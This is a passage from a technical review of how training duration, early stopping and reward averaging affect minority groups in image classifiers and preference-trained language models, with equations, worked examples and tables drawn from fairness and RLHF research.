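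The theorem's assumptions also exclude the 95/5 example, because the majority's loss there doesn't depend on the weight for the minority's feature. The loss therefore has zero curvature in that direction, which makes $\delta$ zero too. Bachoc and colleagues argue that a small penalty on large weights fixes such problems. But $\delta$ then can't exceed the curvature of the penalty, and the minority's gradient would have to be smaller still. The theorem is better suited to cases where the minority needs a slight adjustment to weights the majority already uses than to cases where it needs separate weights.

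### Measuring the delay in image and income classifiers

Bachoc and colleagues measured the delay in an experiment on a two-class version of CIFAR with a 3% minority. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, first on the majority alone and then on all the data. In the second stage, the model took 469 epochs on average to settle at the representative partner, although its weights changed by only 0.6% of their overall size. Two models can therefore have almost identical weights even though only one has learned from the minority.

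Starting at a stereotypical model is a deliberately unfavorable choice. In one comparison, a network that started there needed 600 epochs to get 99% of the minority's training images right, while a network with random initial weights, the ordinary starting point, needed about 140. A developer who stopped training the second network when overall accuracy reached 99% would have stopped at about 100 epochs, so the minority needed about 40% more training than the average.

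On all ten classes of CIFAR-10, they cut one class from 5,000 images to 50 and left the other nine unchanged. ResNet-18's accuracy on the small class stayed near zero for about 60 epochs. They measured the delay as the number of extra epochs the small class needed to reach a given accuracy, as a percentage of the epochs overall accuracy needed to reach it. For ResNet-18 at 90% accuracy, the delay was 292%, so the small class needed nearly four times as much training as the average. The delay fell to 164% with 500 images in the small class, 113% with 1,500 and zero with 4,000.

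| Model | Weights | 50 images, 90% level | 1,500 images, 90% level | 50 images, 99% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 million | 450% | 166% | 62% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 292% | 113% | 61% |
| VGG19 | 20 million | 280% | 112% | 70% |
| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 145% | 64% | 34% |

Larger models generally had shorter delays at the 90% level, but the models also differ in design, and at the 99% level VGG19 had a longer delay than a network one-fortieth its size. ResNet-18's delay drops from 292% at the 90% level to 61% at the 99% level, at least partly because the delay is a percentage of the time overall accuracy takes to reach the level, and reaching 99% takes longer.

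The minority's share of the training set doesn't predict the delay well across datasets. In Adult, a dataset of census records, the minority was high-income women, who made up about 3% of the training set, and the delay was 416%. In EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, the minority was bluish images, which also made up about 3%, and the delay was 45%. Both delays are averages of three runs at the 90% level. Something other than share must account for the ninefold difference, but the comparison can't isolate the cause because the two experiments used different networks and tasks.

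Most of these figures are accuracies on the training data. A network reaches 90% on a class with 50 training images by classifying 45 of them correctly, and after hundreds of epochs it may just have memorised them. The delays therefore measure how long a network takes to fit the minority's examples, which may be shorter than the time it takes to learn a rule that works for new ones, if it ever does. Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training to get a representative model, but caution that very large networks can also learn spurious correlations.

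### When the minority's error rises first

Early in training, a model can get worse on the minority rather than just improve slowly. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, trained a network on two classes in a ratio of 60 to 1. Within the first epoch, it got every example of the large class right and every example of the small class wrong. About 200 epochs later, it still hadn't begun to learn the small class.

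The explanation needs only the two groups' gradients, $g_1$ for the majority and $g_0$ for the minority. A small step of gradient descent changes the minority's loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\|g_0\|^2\,\big(1 + C\cos\alpha\big), \qquad C = \frac{\|g_1\|}{\|g_0\|}$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the gradients. The minority's loss falls only if the bracket is positive. When the gradients are equally large, any angle short of 180° will do. When the majority's is 60 times as large, the angle has to be less than about 91°. Even a slight conflict then makes the minority worse off, and this continues until the majority's gradient has shrunk.

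Early in training, $C$ is roughly the ratio of the groups' sizes, so Francazi and colleagues expect the time needed to learn the minority to grow with that ratio. But they stress that the ratio of gradients is the cause, and that a harder class could have the same effect as a rarer one. To test this, they rescaled the two gradients to equal size before each step. With the whole dataset in every step, the initial drop disappeared. With small batches the drop remained, because a batch contains so few minority examples that their average gradient often points in the wrong direction. Putting equal numbers of both classes in every batch removed the drop with small batches too.

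Conflict between gradients is nearly inherent to classification. Before a network learns to tell the classes apart, it can reduce its loss by giving every input the same answer. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) solves this stage exactly for a linear network and finds that, when classes are imbalanced, early predictions strongly favour the larger class.

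A constant score doesn't help a reward model, because the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the gap between two scores. But the model can still learn a rule that ignores the prompt, such as "firm recommendations are better". In the earlier 90/10 split between firm recommendations and lists of options, suppose the prompt shows which group applies, and the reward model has one feature for the answer's style and another for style combined with the group marker. The two groups push the first feature's weight in opposite directions and the second's in the same direction. By the condition above, the minority's loss rises at first unless the second feature is at least 0.89 times as strong as the first.

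With a weaker marker, this simple model at first gets all of the minority's comparisons wrong, then corrects itself once the majority's comparisons have lost most of their influence. An early checkpoint would seem to show that the model can't learn the minority's preference, even though it learns it later. If the marker's strength is zero, which is the hidden-context case, the model never corrects itself.

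### Two groups with their own rules

*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) gives a different picture of the order of learning. In its setup, each group is a cloud of random inputs with its own variance and its own linear rule for labelling an input +1 or −1. A single linear model learns from both groups by gradient descent on the squared error. Each step uses one example, which is never reused. The model isn't given the example's group, although the example's position provides some information about it if the two clouds have different centres.

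They derived exact learning curves for inputs with very many dimensions. Let $\rho$ be the majority's share, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_0$ the variances of the majority and the minority, and $v$ the squared distance of each cloud's centre from the origin. The two main timescales are

$$\tau_M = \frac{1}{\eta\,(v + \Delta_{\text{mix}})}, \qquad \tau_R = \frac{1}{\eta\,\Delta_{\text{mix}}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{mix}} = \rho\Delta_1 + (1-\rho)\Delta_0$$

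$\tau_M$ is the time the model takes to use the direction that separates the two clouds, and $\tau_R$ is the time it takes to learn the labelling rules. Time is measured as the number of examples divided by the number of dimensions. Both timescales apply to both groups. The model approaches the two groups' rules at the same pace, but the same progress reduces each group's loss by a different amount.

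When the clouds are far apart, $\tau_M$ is much the shorter, and training goes through three phases:

- The model first learns to predict an example's label from the cloud it comes from. This helps the group whose labels are more lopsided, and a larger share can help too.
- Then the group with the higher variance gains faster, because the same change in the weights moves its outputs further.
- In the end, the model lies closer to the rule of the group with the larger product of share and standard deviation.

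In one example, $v$ is 100 and $\Delta_{\text{mix}}$ is 0.2, which makes the second timescale about 500 times longer than the first. The majority, with 75% of the data, leads first, then the higher-variance minority, and then the majority again, so the groups' losses cross twice.

If the clouds share a centre, the first phase disappears and one crossing remains. Suppose the majority has 80% of the data and a variance of 1, the minority has a variance of 4, and the two rules have a cosine similarity of 0.9 (an angle of about 26°). The minority's loss at first falls about twice as fast as the majority's, since the ratio of speeds is close to $\sqrt{4/1}$. But the final preference goes to the majority, because $0.8 \times 1$ is greater than $0.2 \times 2$. For a small learning rate and initial weights of zero, the formulas give these losses:

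| Time, in units of $\tau_R$ | Majority loss | Minority loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 1.05 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 1.82 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| End of training | 0.42 | 0.59 |

The minority's loss reaches its lowest point at 1.05 and then rises for the rest of training, while the average loss keeps falling. Judged by loss, an early checkpoint is best for this minority.

In this example, the two groups' accuracy curves never cross. The model's weights grow in a fixed direction, and that direction alone determines whether an output is positive or negative, so accuracy is about 95% for the majority and 90% for the minority at every checkpoint after the first step. The groups' loss curves do cross, because the minority's loss rises as the model's outputs on the minority's high-variance inputs overshoot the targets of +1 and −1.

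Jain and colleagues did find crossings in accuracy in less simplified settings. When they trained two-layer networks on clouds with different centres, the test errors crossed twice, as the losses did. The same happened with Adam and with deeper networks. The formula for the final preference is only a rough guide in these runs. The majority had a share of 0.7 and a variance of 0.1, and the minority had a variance of 1, so the products of share and standard deviation are 0.22 and 0.30. By the formula, the minority should have finished ahead, but the majority did. The minority did finish ahead when training included a penalty on large weights.

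They also tested the predictions on images, with brightness standing in for variance. In one task, a network had to detect whether a handwritten digit had been rotated. Bright digits made up 10% of the data, and the other 90% were a fifth as bright. At first the network did better on the bright minority, but later it did better on the dim majority. On CIFAR-10, the learning curves for different group shares nearly overlapped for most of training and separated only near the end.

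Their experiment closest to fine-tuning used a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained only a new final layer, on photographs of celebrities. For three pairs of attributes, one group overtook the other in test accuracy during training. In one of these pairs, the model learned to recognise eyeglasses, and the groups were people with and without bags under their eyes. Several other pairs showed no such reversal, so the effect can occur in realistic data but is far from universal.

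### Why the two analyses disagree

The analyses differ most visibly in how strongly the minority's examples pull on the model. Bachoc and colleagues assume that this pull is weak, with the minority's curvature less than an eighth of the majority's. In the linear model, a group's curvature is proportional to its share times its variance. In the worked case, this product is $0.8 \times 1$ for the majority and $0.2 \times 4$ for the minority, so the curvatures are equal and their theorem doesn't apply. With equal variances, a 90/10 split would just meet the theorem's condition (the ratio is 1/9), but an 80/20 split would not. Determining which analysis fits a real dataset therefore requires knowing how strongly the model responds to each group, as well as how many examples each group supplied.

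The claim that share matters last also depends on the two groups having similar rules. When the rules nearly agree, the majority's examples teach the model most of what the minority wants, and a small share costs the minority little at first. The formulas show what happens to the worked case as the similarity falls:

| Cosine similarity of the two rules | Minority's initial speed relative to the majority's |
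|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 0 |

At a similarity of zero, each group's initial speed is proportional to its share times its variance, as in the 95/5 example, so share matters from the first step. When the similarity is below −0.5, the minority's loss rises from the start, as it did in the experiment by Francazi and colleagues, but in this model it never recovers.

The minority's accuracy never recovers because the linear model can't fit both groups. When the groups share a common centre, the model can't tell which group an example belongs to, so it learns a compromise weighted towards the majority. Even at a similarity of zero, the minority's accuracy in the worked case stays at about 65% however long training lasts. By contrast, each image used to train Bachoc and colleagues' classifiers had one correct label, and the networks were large enough to fit nearly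 all the images, so more training could improve the minority's accuracy without reducing the majority's.

Finally, the two analyses differ in how often the model sees each example. The image classifiers went through the same images for tens or hundreds of epochs, so they had plenty of time to memorise rare examples. The model that Jain and colleagues analysed saw every example once, and its loss is the expected loss on new examples. Preference training usually lasts about one epoch, so in this respect it is closer to their model. In the 90/10 example, one epoch contains 1,000 comparisons from the minority. The model sees each of them only once and has little chance to memorise them, so any catching up within that epoch has to come from learning a rule that many of them share.

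## When groups disagree about the same question

More training helped the minority in the image experiments because every image had one correct label, which isn't the case under hidden context. Suppose annotators compare the same two answers to a question, 70% choose A and 30% choose B, and the dataset doesn't record who they are. A reward model gives each answer one score, so its ranking can't match both groups' choices, however long it trains.

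### The reward gap stops growing

Let $\Delta = r(A) - r(B)$ be the gap between the two scores. The average Bradley-Terry loss on these comparisons, and its slope, are

$$L(\Delta) = -0.7\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.3\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - 0.7$$

The slope is zero only where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$, so gradient descent converges to

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

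At that point the majority's comparisons push the gap up with a strength of 0.7 × 0.3, and the minority's push it down with a strength of 0.3 × 0.7. When the two groups had separate features, the minority's growing share of the push let it catch up. Here both groups push on the same number, so the two pushes cancel and the gap stops changing.

If the gap starts at zero, the first update puts A ahead, and from then on the reward model matches 70% of the comparisons. Further training changes only the size of the gap. The loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.61 and stays there.

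At this stage, the reward model still represents the minority, because a gap of 0.85 correctly corresponds to 30% of people choosing B. Whether the language model ever gives answer B depends on how the next stage uses the gap.

### What the KL penalty does with a small gap

By the formula for the policy that KL-penalised training aims for, the odds of the two answers become

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \, e^{\Delta/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

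If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the result depends only on $\beta$, the weight of the penalty:

| $\beta$ | Odds of A to B | How often the model gives B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 to 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 4,800 to 1 | 0.02% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case *preference collapse*, where the model virtually disregards the minority's preference. Without a KL penalty, even a 51/49 split makes the model always give the majority's answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the pressure towards a single outcome to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only opposes.

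The model reproduces the 70/30 split when $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model is even-handed, but real reference models rarely are. If the reference model already gives A four times as often as B, $\beta = 1$ produces odds of 9.3 to 1, or roughly 90/10. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two reference models, based on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the probability of one response relative to the other was usually close to 0 or 1. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a response's probability shrinks roughly exponentially as the response gets longer. The measurement is therefore hard to interpret as a loss of viewpoints, since a model can express the same view in many wordings, each with a tiny probability.

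Their remedy, *preference matching*, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how spread out the model's answers are:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \log\pi(y \mid x)\right] \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(y \mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)}$$

In the example this gives exactly 70/30, whatever the reference model's probabilities are. But the bonus also rewards gibberish, because most possible strings of tokens are meaningless. The OPT model's perplexity, which is high for unpredictable text, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to responses to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability. This reduced the divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. Zero would be a perfect match, so much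 of the mismatch remained.

### With more than two answers, the majority can lose

Averaging always favours the larger group when there are only two answers, but with three or more, the result also depends on which other answers the annotators compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given unlimited comparisons of random pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

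Suppose annotators rank three answers to a question about a medical decision: a firm recommendation, a list of options and a bare referral to a doctor. Sixty percent rank them in that order. The other 40% put the list first, the referral second and the firm recommendation last.

| Answer | Preferred to the firm recommendation | Preferred to the list | Preferred to the referral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
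| Firm recommendation | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| List of options | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Referral | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks the list first, although 60% of annotators prefer the firm recommendation. If the developer had left out the referral, which is nobody's first choice, the firm recommendation would have ranked first. So the developer's choice of which answers to compare can decide which group's preferred answer ranks first, and longer training doesn't change this.

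Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fully solve the problem either, because comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always rank answers correctly by average benefit using comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In their college-admissions example, the comparisons can't show how much more low-income students care about seeing the Pell Grant information than everyone else cares about not seeing it.

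They also found averaging in a real dataset, where some annotators had judged answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, and the reward model's training data didn't show which. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, and one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so for 4%. The one trained on both did so for 25%, which was not what either group of annotators had asked for.

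### How a longer run removes an answer

The formulas so far describe where training ends. To see the path, take a model that starts out giving A and B equally often, and let $p$ be the probability of A and $z$ the log-odds of A over B. If gradient ascent adjusts $z$ directly, then

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\,(\Delta - \beta z)$$

The log-odds rise steadily from 0 to $\Delta/\beta$, so B becomes rarer at every step. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model takes about four times as many steps to reach a 90/10 mixture as to reach 70/30, and about 50 times as many to reach 99/1. An early checkpoint can therefore give the minority's answer fairly often even if the final model almost never does.

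One checkpoint would match the annotators exactly, but only by coincidence, because nothing in the objective changes at that point. Xiao and colleagues similarly argue that early stopping can reduce the bias but can't eliminate it, because the target is biased. The timing would differ in a real run, where the model learns from sampled answers and shares weights across questions.

Researchers have repeatedly found that models' responses become less varied during reinforcement learning. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that response entropy fell continuously during training. Most other measurements come from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and from GRPO, a training method that compares several sampled answers to the same question. In *ReCo* (2026), a small mathematics model's reward rose quickly under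 GRPO while its sampled answers became steadily more alike. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy and the variety of wording fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

The length of supervised fine-tuning also affects how much variety is left to lose. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compared models that had gone through different numbers of epochs of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO:

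| Epochs of supervised fine-tuning | Token entropy at GRPO step 10 | Token entropy at GRPO step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.078 | 0.049 |
| 5.8 | 0.018 | 0.004 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model with the longest fine-tuning had a little over half the entropy of the other (0.120 against 0.227). By step 10 it had less than a quarter, and by step 400 about a twelfth. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts also fell, from 53% at step 50 to 18% at step 200.

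Two other results suggest that an answer could disappear even if no group of annotators votes against it. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the distinct answers a model gave to each training question and found that variety fell even on questions the model had never solved. This loss of variety had spread from questions where training rewarded a particular answer. If preference training works the same way, learning one right answer to uncontroversial questions could reduce the range of answers the model gives to contested ones.

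In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every valid output earned the same reward. Very small models trained with a weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.02$) still concentrated on a few outputs in runs from all eight random starting points, and about 99.6% of their outputs were valid. A model of the same type that covered the target distribution much better produced valid outputs only 43% of the time, so at least in models this small, greater variety came with much lower quality.

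Entropy can also fail to reflect the kind of variety that matters here. *REI* (2026) tracked seven training methods over 50 steps of reinforcement learning on an idea-generation task. Token entropy converged similarly under all seven, and the wording became only slightly less varied, but the outputs mainly lost variety in the kinds of ideas. A model could likewise stop giving the minority's answer while still varying its phrasing.

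### Reinforcement learning isn't always the stage that narrows

The strongest evidence against blaming reinforcement learning comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks from 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model family with 7 billion weights, and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the pretrained model's diversity.

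| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of diversity happened during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning slightly increased diversity in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues link the Think line's large early loss to its training examples, which came from only two teacher models. On PRISM, the dataset of feedback from many countries, the Think line lost 78% of its diversity.

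These results don't contradict the 70/30 calculation, because this reinforcement learning used mainly checkable rewards and, in the Think line, no KL penalty. They show that the name of a training stage is a poor guide to how much it narrows a model's answers. The comparison also covers only the ends of stages, so it can't show whether diversity fell and recovered within a stage.

Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, which were worth losing. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated this loss from the loss of variety among correct answers. The loss among correct answers made up 83% of the total on an instruction-following test but only 38% on a programming test.

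### Whether the model can still give the answer on request

A model that stops giving answer B by default might still give it when a user asks for it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this with everyday dilemmas that set one cultural value against its opposite, such as individual choice against loyalty to a group. They trained models towards one side and, at each checkpoint, measured the default answer and whether the model followed instructions to take either side.

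With supervised fine-tuning, the models' default answers moved almost entirely to the trained side within a small fraction of the first epoch. Their ability to take the other side declined with further training. The share of questions on which they could follow instructions to take either side fell from 88% before training to 0.9% after three epochs. By then, they usually couldn't identify which answer matched the opposing value. Both effects also appeared with DPO and reinforcement learning, and in reinforcement learning, weakening the KL penalty made them worse.

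This is a more serious loss than a one-sided default, and it depends more on the length of the run. A minority might be able to override the default after a short run but not after a longer one. But a small amount of extra training on identifying which answer matched which value brought the success rate back above 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. Some of that recovery may have come from the extra training prompts being similar to the test prompts. The original training data was also entirely one-sided, so a 70/30 split would probably do less damage over the same number of steps.

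### When each comparison has only one label

The reward gap of 0.85 depends on many people comparing the same two answers. In most preference datasets, each pair gets only one label. If the one annotator chose A, the observed split for that pair is 100/0, and no finite gap minimises the loss.

Suppose 80% of people prefer the first of two answers, but the few labels in the dataset all happen to favour that answer. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best policy under the DPO loss then gives the second answer zero probability, however large the KL weight. A larger weight only slows the approach to zero.

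The margins become extreme long before that. With $\beta = 0.1$, a DPO model that is 99% confident about a comparison has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer by about $10^{20}$ relative to the reference model. If the same comparison were labeled repeatedly and the labels split 70/30, DPO would stop at a factor of 4,800, as would reinforcement learning with a perfectly fitted reward model.

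Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 questions, each labelled once, and people split 70/30 in the same way on every question. About 300 labels will favour the minority's style of answer. Early in training, the model learns what the questions have in common and favours the majority's style on all of them, which gets about 70% of the training comparisons right. Over many epochs, a large network can memorise the other 300 or so and approach 100% training accuracy.

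The minority then seems to have caught up, but which questions get the minority's style of answer depends only on who happened to label them. On new questions with the same split, no model can average better than 70% accuracy, and one that copied the label of the most similar training question would get 58%. Stopping early is sensible here because the extra epochs mostly fit chance differences in who labelled what.

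Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model partly protects against this problem, because in practice developers regularise it, which keeps it from reaching the infinite scores that would fit single labels exactly. They also proposed a variant of DPO called IPO, which gives each comparison a finite target margin. This limits overconfidence but gives the model no information about which group a user belongs to.

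### When a single answer is the right one

Losing the minority's answer isn't always a fault. If 30% of annotators prefer an answer that contains a false medical claim, a model that reproduces this split will repeat the claim to 30% of the people who ask. Dierking and colleagues note that post-training is meant to narrow a model's behaviour, since developers want good behaviour to be reliable and bad behaviour rare. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

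Matching also has a drawback when both answers are reasonable. A model that always gives A satisfies 70% of users. A model that gives A to a random 70% of users and B to the rest satisfies only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because most members of the minority still get A and some members of the majority now get B. The mixture satisfies 30% of the minority instead of none, but which members benefit is random.

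Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, separate three goals that this example mixes. A model can cover the range of views that people hold, adapt to a view that the user specifies, or give each answer as often as the population would. Preference matching aims only at the third. A single answer that explains both positions could achieve the first, even if the model gave it every time. If nearly everyone agrees, a model that nearly always gives the shared answer represents them accurately.

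These are good reasons to accept a single answer on some questions, but reward averaging can't identify which ones. It depends on how many annotators chose each answer, so it suppresses a minority's answer whether that answer is correct or mistaken. When the disagreement is reasonable, a developer could make the majority's answer the default and rely on users to say when they want something else. This works only if the developer stops training or repairs the model before it loses the ability to respond to those requests.

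## Classifier experiments on stopping time and group gaps

Classifiers are useful for testing stopping times because each image or record has a correct label, so researchers can count the mistakes in each group. In these experiments, whether longer training is fairer depends on the dataset and the training objective. Stopping ordinary training early has hurt small groups badly on some datasets and made no difference on others. When the training objective targets the worst-off group, stopping early can help that group a great deal.

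### Equal numbers, unequal difficulty

Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, gave each group the same number of images so that group size could not cause a gap. They took two pairs of classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. ResNet-18 easily told flowers from aquatic mammals but had more trouble telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Bell and Sagun then merged the pairs into one task with two labels, each covering one class from each pair, and treated the easy pair and the hard pair as two groups.

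A network trained only on the hard group would do worse than one trained only on the easy group, so some gap is expected. Bell and Sagun therefore measured how much joint training changes it:

$$k = \frac{d_{\text{joint}}}{d_{\text{separate}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{separate}}$ is the gap in test accuracy between networks trained on one group each, and $d_{\text{joint}}$ is the gap between the two groups in a single network trained on both. If separate training gives a 10-point gap and $k$ is 1.2, joint training gives a 12-point gap.

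Across 30 such tasks, $k$ was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much simpler network. LeNet's result is weak evidence in its favor, because its average accuracy was poor and it may have done badly on both groups. Widening ResNet-18 reduced $k$ almost to 1.

ResNet-18's $k$ peaked near 1.2 early in training, then settled slightly above 1. Stopping early therefore makes the amplification only modestly worse, and training longer didn't remove the gap. In the flowers-and-mammals task, the network eventually classified every training image correctly in both groups, but its test accuracy stayed lower for the hard group.

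Bell and Sagun found similar effects with real social groups. They used FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled with annotators' impressions of each person's age, race and gender. They gave each racial group the same number of photographs and the same mix of ages, then trained ResNet-18 to classify age. The model did worst on faces labelled black. All but one of the performance gaps between this group and the others were larger than predicted from training on each group separately, whereas the gaps for faces labelled white were smaller than predicted.

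Their other case was Dollar Street, a set of photographs from households around the world. With equal numbers of images from each income quartile, joint training widened the gap between the poorest quartile and each of the others. This comparison is less well controlled because they couldn't match the mix of objects across quartiles.

Balancing the numbers therefore doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. Adding about 60% more photographs of faces labelled black reduced the gap substantially, while sampling the existing ones twice as often helped less. If preference training behaves similarly, a developer with equal numbers of comparisons from two groups may still need more from the group whose preferences are harder to learn.

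### Fitting a small group without learning its rule

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied data in which a shortcut works for most examples and fails for a small group. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on three datasets:

- Waterbirds asks whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. The background usually gives the answer away, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
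- CelebA asks whether a celebrity's hair is blond or dark. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.
- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, but not always.

They compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of the worst-off group. Group DRO requires group labels for the training examples, but not at test time. The table gives test accuracy on the worst-off group.

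| Dataset | Ordinary, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, full training | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 6.7% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 25.0% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.0% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Under ordinary training, stopping early severely hurt accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, hurt it less in CelebA and made no difference in MultiNLI. On CelebA, average accuracy fell by only 0.2 points while the worst group's accuracy fell by 16. On Waterbirds, the network whose training stopped early got only 7% of the worst group's *training* images right. Guessing would have got half of them right, so it was probably classifying by background.

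After full training, the ordinary networks got at least 99.9% of the worst group's training examples right, but only 41% to 66% of its test examples. They had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that works for new ones. A network can fit 56 waterbirds on land by recognising those particular photographs, and still rely on the background for every other bird. The same may be true of the minority images in Bachoc and colleagues' experiments.

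Worst-group test accuracy depends on how well the network fits the group's training examples and how well it generalises to new ones. Stopping early improves generalisation because the network has less time to memorise, but it doesn't help if the network hasn't fitted the group. Group DRO solves this by making the network fit the group. When training stopped early on CelebA, the worst group's training accuracy was 85% under group DRO and 14% under ordinary training. A strong penalty on large weights had much the same effect as early stopping on the two image datasets.

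Group DRO alone often achieved little. Once a network fits every training example, every group's training loss is close to zero, so minimizing the worst group's loss has little further effect.

These results also show limits to what a better choice of checkpoint could achieve. Sagawa and colleagues ran a wider search, choosing the stopping epoch by the worst group's validation accuracy and trying different penalties. Ordinary training then reached worst-group accuracies of 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI, compared with 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% for group DRO. On both image datasets, changing the objective helped the minority far more than choosing the best stopping point under the old one.

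### When more training replaces the shortcut

In one version of Jain and colleagues' linear model, a shortcut gave the right answer for 90% of examples. The model relied on the shortcut at first, but with longer training it dropped the shortcut and learned the true rule almost perfectly. Unlike Sagawa and colleagues' networks, this model saw each example only once. This suggests that longer training helps a minority more when it adds new examples from that minority than when it repeats the same few.

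How easily a shortcut takes over depends on both its strength and how often it works. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for a linear model to favour the shortcut:

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

$\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the true feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples on which the shortcut is right. In tests on synthetic data, the highest loss on the minority's examples changed as the condition predicted. A shortcut that is right on 95% of examples takes over when it is 1.1 times as strong as the true feature, while one that is right on 60% has to be five times as strong.

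A network may also have learned more about the minority than its test score suggests. *FairDropout* (2025) trained a network on CelebA with some neurons reserved for memorising particular examples. With those neurons active, worst-group test accuracy levelled off at about 45%. Switching them off after training raised accuracy to about 80%. The other neurons had evidently learned a rule that worked for most of the minority, and the memorised details were interfering with that rule.

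### More recent tests of stopping rules

Later results are also mixed. *FAST-CAD* (2025) used group DRO to train a stroke-diagnosis model, and the accuracy gap between groups fell from 12.8% to 2.3% over 500 epochs. Long training can therefore help under a group-robust objective, although full training cancelled most of group DRO's benefit in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. The results may differ because the stroke model hadn't memorised its training data.

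*Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (2026) studied federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server repeatedly averages the copies. Its stopping rule limits how long each device trains between averages. On a handwriting dataset, average accuracy for the worst-off tenth of devices was 73.1% with the rule and 69.6% with a fixed schedule that ran nearly twice as many epochs. Across five settings, the rule's mean accuracy was never more than a point below that of a tuned standard method. However, the rule controls how far the copies drift apart, not when the whole run ends.

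*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) found that fairness scores generally varied more with the early-stopping condition than with the underlying network.

Another option is to stop training on each example once the model has learned it. This should leave more of the training for examples the model learns slowly, but *Instance-dependent Early Stopping* (2025) found almost no effect on the gap between men and women when a network predicted which celebrities annotators had rated attractive. The difference in how often it predicted "attractive" for men and for women was 0.454 with the method and 0.461 without it.

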